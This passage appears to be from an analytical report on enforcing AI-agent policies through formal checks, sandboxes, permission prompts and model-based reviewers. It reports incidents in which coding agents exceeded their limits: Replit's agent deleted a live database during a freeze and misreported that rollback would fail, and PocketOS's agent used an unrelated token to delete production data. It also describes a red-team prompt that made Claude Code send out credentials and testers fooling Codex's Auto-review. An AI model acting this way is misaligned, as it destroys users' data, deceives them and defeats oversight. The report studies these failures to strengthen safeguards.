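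The team then sorted the rules of three benchmarks: the airline part of τ²-bench; CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car; and MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so the team had language models generate one, partly through an automated analysis of possible hazards.

| Benchmark | Statements examined | Requirements on the agent | Enforceable by a program |
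|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 120 | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 |

In total, a program could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 need only simple measures, most often checking a call's arguments against stored data. Five need temporal logic or information-flow control.

This share is much higher than ActPlane's 45%, and far fewer of the rules need history. One reason is that an airline's database already records the results of earlier steps, such as whether a passenger has flown, so a check can look them up, while no comparable record shows whether the tests have passed since the last edit. Hong and colleagues also allowed changes to the tools, while ActPlane has to work with whatever programs the agent runs.

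Some of these simple checks enforce less than the rule they replace. To ensure that customers cancel only their own tickets, the team added a `user_id` argument to the cancellation tool and compared it with the ticket's owner. This catches an agent that confuses two customers. But if a lookup tool returns the owner's ID, an agent talking to a stranger can copy it into the call and pass the check. Taking the ID from the customer's login would prevent this.

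Hong and colleagues judged 34 of the 88 medical rules enforceable and hand-coded 23 of them. Of the other 11, the benchmark already implemented one, and ten required medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A programmer could write the check for dosage units in minutes, but only after a pharmacist had supplied the list. The team judged another 23 rules unenforceable and excluded the remaining 31 because these gave information, concerned the whole system or didn't fit the available tools.

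### Does the translation mean the same thing?

A formal rule can be valid but not mean what its author intended, so *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) treats translation as a point of failure separate from the solver.

The most discouraging figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of simple planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into a formal planning language. The same puzzle can be written in many ways, so a program checks whether the translation has the same starting position and goal as the reference. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid code and 94.4% described a puzzle a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. Dantas and colleagues give 34.2% for the best fine-tuned model and conclude that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe.

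That conclusion is stronger than these numbers support. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and about four fifths of the benchmark's puzzles contain more than 40 facts. A model that translated each fact correctly 97% of the time, independently, would get a whole 40-fact puzzle right only about 30% of the time. Policy rules are usually much shorter, and 74% of the ActPlane translations had at most two clauses. The benchmark better supports the conclusion that a successful solver run is weak evidence that the translation is correct, since about three quarters of the solvable translations were wrong.

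Newer results for temporal logic look far better. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares several candidate formulas and refines them until they agree, reports 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered sets of sentences. But it first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. This is fair for a benchmark, because an ambiguous sentence has no single correct translation to score against, but a shop can't delete the ambiguous parts of its policy. On real driving laws, the main obstacle was that the formal language lacked terms for things the laws mentioned.

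Ambiguity also makes it harder to define a correct translation. *FOL-Proof* (2026) accepts a formula if it matches at least one admissible reading of the sentence. A translator can hardly do better from the sentence alone, but the monitor will then enforce that reading even if the rule's author meant another. Most organizations also have no correct formal version to compare a translation against. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) works around this for medical-device software by formalizing each requirement several times and treating disagreement between the versions as a sign of hidden ambiguity.

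In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried a related method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates a rule into logic, turns the logic back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Before any repair, they were equivalent for 45% to 66% of rules, depending on the model and the set of laws. After up to three rounds of repair, the best configuration reached 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law.

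These are rates of agreement, which can exceed accuracy. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second translation will match the first. A separate language model flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the matching rules, but it was a small, general-purpose model with known weaknesses. Rules that no method could repair tended to have exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depended on another fact, or terms missing from the formal vocabulary.

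### What 99% soundness means

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which translates a company's policy into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) reports that ARc's soundness was 99.4% when nobody had reviewed the translated policies.

Soundness here is one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrongful approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. ARc approved 169 of the 1,131 answers it should have approved (14.9%) and 10 of the 558 it should have rejected, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. Each decision also depends on translating both the policy and the answer, and the overall score doesn't show which translation caused an error.

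Human review helped in a case study of Ryanair's refund policy. After several hours of corrections, the share of correct answers that ARc approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrongful approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 questions, and the reviewers held out just a third of them while making the corrections.

ARc's translations mostly erred towards caution, but machine-written rules can also be too permissive. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots, the rules rarely flagged a safe action (about 96% precision) but missed more than a quarter of the hazardous ones (about 71% recall).

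### A translation that blocked nearly every write

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automatically translated Hong and colleagues' 88 medical rules into Cedar, the authorization language. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the policies, Cedar's own tools checked them for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second language model judged whether they matched the original text. The team then replayed recorded agent runs through the policies. These are the results for runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record:

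| How the agent reached the records | Ordinary runs blocked | Adversarial runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Eight specific tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| The same tools with hand-coded checks | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues present this as a strength, because the translation covers more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules do. But the policies blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that contained a write, six fewer than a single line of Cedar denying every write would have blocked. The ordinary tasks were legitimate requests, such as ordering a medication, and many of them can't be completed without a write.

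The blocks may still have been correct. Two of the rules require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before any write, and an agent could easily skip both steps. Each of these rules fired 416 times, which suggests they fired on the same calls, perhaps on every attempted write. But this would also happen if the recordings didn't contain the confirmation in the form the rule expected. Since Cedar keeps no history, the rule would then deny every write, including those the user approved.

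The block rate can't distinguish these explanations because nobody labelled the calls as permitted or forbidden. It measures how often the policies intervene. The baggage gate in an earlier experiment also intervened often, and it was wrong 19 times out of 20. The team also had another model copy additional limits from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools, so some of the Cedar rules weren't translations of the policy. Someone would have to label a sample of blocked and allowed calls by hand to measure accuracy, and run a live test to see whether an agent can finish its task after a block.

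### What escapes

Some rules are hard to formalize because the people who wrote them haven't settled what they mean. Hong and colleagues planned to write verifiable rules for 20 benchmarks that lacked them, but found that the tasks contradicted each other. One sales benchmark has two tasks that no single privacy rule could fit, whether it was written in English or in logic. In one, the agent should refuse to say whether a lead is qualified "considering recent discussions", because that would violate privacy. In the other, it should answer almost the same question when it is worded "after assessing recent discussions".

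Other rules are clear enough to a person, but checking them requires judging free text. For example, a medical assistant may be required to remain neutral, or an airline agent to state only what the customer or its tools have supplied. A program can compare a dollar amount in a message with the database, but it has no general way to determine whether a reassuring sentence about a delayed flight follows from the tool results.

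Exceptions cause trouble even when the policy states them. Ryanair's policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. ARc's automatic translation made the denial absolute, so it contradicted the exceptions. The policy also leaves unclear whether a passenger who waited out a five-hour delay and then travelled can claim a refund. R2 (refund only to the original payment method or a gift card already on the account) has an exception that isn't stated. If the customer has closed the card and has no gift card, a strict check blocks every possible refund, although the shop surely wants to pay.

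Rules that depend on intent are even harder to formalize. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a checkable substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I'd like something for the hotel I had to book" would then get no compensation. Many of the ActPlane rules that depend on the current task are difficult for the same reason, because a program can check that someone pressed an "approve" button but not what they thought they were approving.

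Finally, some rules impose a duty to act. A common kind in the ActPlane files requires the agent to update the documentation whenever the software's behaviour changes. A monitor can refuse a commit until some documentation file has changed, but an agent can pass that check by moving a comma. To enforce the rule itself, a program would have to recognize both the change in behaviour and an adequate description of it. Even then, blocking an action doesn't make the agent perform another one (see the theory section).

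### R5 as a checkable rule

R5 (do not pressure the customer) becomes checkable, as noted earlier, if the shop defines pressure as a repeated offer of store credit. Suppose such offers are the shop's main worry. It could add a function, `offer_store_credit`, that shows the customer a fixed sentence and two buttons, and then enforce this rule:

```
deny offer_store_credit(order)
  if offer_store_credit(order) is already in the trace
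  or the customer has chosen a refund for this order
```

To stop the agent from making the offer in its own words, the chat software would also block any message from the agent that contains "store credit". Both checks are deterministic, and any two employees would agree on whether a run broke them. But the new rule gives the right verdict on only some cases:

| What the agent does | R5 as the shop meant it | Checkable version |
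|---|---|---|
| Offers store credit again after a refusal | forbidden | blocked |
| Says, falsely, that card refunds often go missing | forbidden | allowed |
| Asks "are you sure?" three times before paying | forbidden | allowed |
| Explains store credit to a customer who asks how it works | allowed | blocked |

The shop could add a rule for each of the middle two cases, but every new rule would introduce its own mistakes, and the agent could find other ways to pressure customers. The checkable version also doesn't account for circumstances. Even one cheerful offer may be too much for a customer returning a gift bought for someone who has since died.

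The rewrite is still useful because it reliably stops the most common form of the behaviour the shop was worried about, if the shop guessed correctly which form is most common. But reporting its results as compliance with R5 would be a mistake.

### What to do with the remaining rules

One option is to ask a person, which takes the least effort while the policy is being written. Ryanair's staff could settle the five-hour question once, and the answer would apply to every later customer. Asking about individual actions takes more effort but suits rare exceptions, such as the closed card. Hong and colleagues recommend that the software request confirmation directly instead of relying on the agent to ask and report the answer, which also prevents the agent from inventing an approval. For R5, an employee would have to read every message before the customer received it, so using the agent would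 save little work.

A classifier can read every message, but soundness then becomes probabilistic, as *Position* (2026) points out. The ARc tests illustrate the tradeoff. On the same questions, a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning approved 622 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, while ARc approved 169 and 10, so the judge gained about 12 correct approvals for each additional wrongful one. By these figures, the judge is the better choice if a wrongful approval harms the company less than 12 unnecessary referrals to an employee. That may be true for a slightly pushy sentence but is probably false for a refund to a thief. The comparison also involved no attackers, and the wrong answers came from mechanical changes to correct ones, so the ratio could be quite different in a real shop.

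The shop can sometimes avoid the question by redesigning the tool so that the agent can't make the bad call. If the refund function has no argument for the destination and always pays the original card, the agent can't break R2 through it. In Hong and colleagues' medical tests, even a modest redesign seemed to help. When they replaced general web requests with eight specific tools, before adding any checks, the share of ordinary runs with a violation fell from 39% to 23%. That comparison is a little uncertain because they couldn't classify about 10% of the ordinary runs with web requests. On adversarial tasks, the share fell from 78% to 62%. Task success fell from 64% with web requests to 59% with the specific tools, then rose to 67% once the team added its checks.

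A redesign can also cover some of what the agent tells the customer. After a refund, the software can display the amount from the payment record, so the customer sees the correct figure whatever the agent writes. But a tool that always refunds the original card is less flexible, since it can't send the money to a gift card or deal with a closed account. Redesign is also much harder for a coding agent with a shell, because the shell's usefulness comes from being able to run almost anything.

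The last option is to leave the rule in the prompt. This is reasonable when a violation does little harm, and many rules in instruction files are preferences of this kind. Hong and colleagues kept even the enforced rules in the prompt in all their tests, but they note that removing them would shorten the prompt and might help the model follow the remaining rules. For R5, the shop could state the full rule in the prompt, enforce the limit of one offer, and have a judge review a sample of finished conversations for pressure that the limit misses.

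## Evidence from agents in use: incidents, permission prompts and products

Researchers choose what an agent can access in an experiment, but in everyday use it can often access whatever files and passwords are on the developer's machine. The last check on what it does with them may be a person clicking "approve". The best-documented cases involve coding agents.

### Replit: a freeze stated only in the prompt

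In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-English requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission, but the agent deleted the app's live database during the freeze. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and about as many on companies, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, though he recovered the data anyway.

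The agent could do this because the app used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realized. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to change live data, the deletion would have failed regardless of the prompt. The freeze is also easy to express as a checkable rule (deny every write while a switch is on), but SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze on Replit.

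Replit responded by separating the development and live databases, restricting the agent to the development one by default, and making it easier to restore earlier versions. Replit now tells users that changes made during development don't directly modify live data. The agent's code can still modify live data once the user publishes it, because it then runs against the live database.

Replit also announced a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubted that it would be an enforceable freeze. The answer depends on whether the mode removes the agent's tools for making changes or only tells the model not to use them.

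### PocketOS: a token with too much access

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. In April 2026 its agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch while working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system. According to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and sent one deletion request. The volume contained the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

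Here a formal limit existed, but it allowed too much. Railway's software checked the token and correctly found that it authorized the request. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that Railway did offer narrower tokens but its process for creating tokens didn't make that choice obvious.

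A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, though. Abdelwahab describes Railway's workspace and project tokens as limiting where a program can act but not which operations it can perform there, and a token for managing production domains needs access to production. Crane wants tokens limited by operation. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion.

It is less clear that the agent broke a written rule. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The rule it quoted on destructive actions covers "destructive/irreversible git commands". Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so a monitor that enforced the rule as written would have allowed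 it. No program can check the other rule it quoted, which was never to guess.

Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits, which is a good reason to test a planning mode before relying on it.

Railway eventually recovered the data. It then extended its dashboard's safeguard to its API, so that a deleted volume can be restored for 48 hours (Railway, 2026). This works a little like the edit automata in the theory section, which hold an action back before it takes full effect. An agent can still request a deletion, and the safeguard helps only if someone notices within 48 hours.

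### Limits that checked the wrong thing

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. That article and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both trace the mistake to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. The agent apparently misjudged where the test copy ended, so repeating the instruction more firmly probably wouldn't have helped.

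A path check that doesn't follow links could fail in the same way. If `C:\test\src` is a junction to the real project, the path of a file inside it still begins with the permitted folder, so the check would pass. The remedy, which Anthropic describes for its desktop agent Cowork, is to follow links to their real location before checking a path.

Two months later, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross writes that the professor recovered them only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. PocketOS's volume backups were in the same volume that the agent deleted.

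Cowork's network allow-list let an agent upload files to an attacker's account (see the section on sandboxes). Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The check now covers the account receiving the data as well as the server.

A check can also come too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Until Anthropic fixed the problem, the program read the folder's settings before asking, and those settings could include commands to run at startup. An attacker's command could therefore run before the user answered.

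During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. A defence based on detecting departures from the user's wishes would not catch this, because the user supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have worked. The refund agent has a similar problem when the customer giving it instructions is a thief.

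### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in the number looking alarming. Even a perfect list would not give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the runs that went well. Incidents also can't show whether enforced rules fail less often than rules stated in prompts, because that comparison requires the number of runs under each, ideally on similar tasks.

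Reporting is also selective. A deleted database is hard to miss, and its owner has good reason to complain in public. If a refund agent opened orders without confirming anyone's identity (R1), or pressured customers into accepting store credit (R5), the shop might never find out. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit reprints press coverage such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), so the incidents it records are, like the press's, skewed somewhat toward dramatic stories.

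Successful blocks get even less coverage. Anthropic has published three examples of its own. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt. These examples come from a product announcement, which is unlikely to include cases the check missed.

Individual incidents are still useful for finding out which check was missing. They can also disprove a claim that something can't happen.

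### Why permission prompts are a weak check

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before letting it write to files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic earlier reported that users approved about 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

Both figures could be consistent with careful review. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, someone has to plant a dangerous request and see whether they approve it.

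Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, which uses a language model to review actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

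Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the usual explanation, approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. The study probably overstates how careless developers are with their own code, but permission prompts would be a strong check only if the overstatement were very large.

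Prompts also lead people to switch off the protection. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or set Claude Code to stop prompting for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Many users have standing rules that allow any command beginning with `python`. Such a rule permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs.

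OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and they interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice them in time to prevent damage.

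### Sandboxes and automatic approval

The simplest way to reduce the number of prompts is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs to leave. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. It stresses that the sandbox must restrict both files and the network, since an agent with open network access could send out any key it can read.

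Codex has a similar default. It starts with network access off and can usually change files only in the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A second agent reviewed the other 720, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. It approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and the other three led to a question for the user.

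In Claude Code's auto mode, ordinary code first allows a fixed list of harmless tools and edits inside the project, and everything else goes to a model judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the judge to approve an action, and text planted in a web page can't reach the judge directly. But the judge also can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it, whereas a monitor that records provenance, such as FORGE, could.

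Both companies have published error rates for their reviewers:

| Reviewer | Test cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% missed |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% missed |
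| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% rejected |

The two products can't be compared from these rows, because each company wrote its own tests. The first row is the most relevant to the incidents above, but its 17% is nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The OpenAI reviewer's 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack. It rises to 9.8% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor.

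In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the judge treats a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Intent was also one of the hardest things to formalize in the studies of written rules. Using a language model as the judge makes it possible to apply a rule that depends on intent, but the model still has to guess what the user meant.

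The closest thing to a field comparison of manual approval and auto mode comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong. A language model graded the harm. Because users chose their own mode, the difference could partly reflect what they were working on.

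Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have rejected. They add that a model hiding its intentions could also do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

### Policy engines and fixed rules in products

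OpenAI (2026) publishes parts of the Codex configuration it uses for its own engineers. Administrators set requirements that users can't override, such as keeping Codex in a sandbox. Other rules match the beginning of a command. One of them lets Codex run commands starting with `kubectl get`, which display information about running services, without approval.

Rules of this kind are deterministic and easy to read, but they can cover more than their author intended. Taken alone, the `kubectl` rule also allows `kubectl get secrets -o yaml`, which displays stored passwords and keys. At OpenAI, another rule or the engineer's own permissions may well block that command, but a company that copied only the published example would have to check whether anything in its own setup does.

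Amazon sells a policy feature based on Cedar, the authorization language described earlier, as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Cedar keeps no history, so R1 would still require additional software.

Claude Code's web version has a narrower check that is easier to verify. The agent works in a sandbox that never contains the user's real GitHub credentials. When it sends code to GitHub, a proxy outside the sandbox confirms that the code is going to the permitted branch and only then adds the credentials. An agent that searched this sandbox for a more powerful GitHub token, as PocketOS's agent searched for a Railway token, wouldn't find one.

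Railway has added rules specifically for agents. According to its documentation, the command for deleting files from a volume will not run when an AI agent invokes it. This protects against an agent that uses the command, but PocketOS's agent sent a request straight to the API and never used Railway's command-line program.

Railway also offers a server through which agents can manage projects with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed tools limit which operations an agent can request through the server, but the agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. It could also bypass the server if an old token is still on the disk. Abdelwahab's claim that with this design "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

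### FORGE in Copilot Chat and OpenClaw

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* includes two case studies in which FORGE, its Datalog monitor, runs with software that people already use. The paper presents them separately from its quantitative evaluations, so they are better evidence that FORGE can work with such software than of how often it prevents harm or interferes with normal use.

The first involves Copilot Chat, an agent in Microsoft's code editor VS Code. The policy requires a security scan before the agent pushes code, which means sending it to a shared repository. A rule of this kind could look like this:

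```
Deny(a) :- PushesCode(a, version), not ScanPassed(version).
```

Without the `version`, the agent could scan the code, change it and push the new version unscanned. The rule also blocks any push with no recorded scan. But FORGE could miss a push inside a script, as monitors of tool calls often do. A team that controls the repository could add the same check there, where it would apply to every push from a person or an agent.

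The other case study concerns privacy between agents in OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose draft reply, in the earlier example, revealed why its owner was unavailable. FORGE had a model judge check the draft before another agent could receive it. Checking before delivery is important because the owner's monitor can't control what the other agent does with a message. A private detail can't be taken back once it has reached someone else's agent, unlike a deleted volume, which can stay recoverable for 48 hours.
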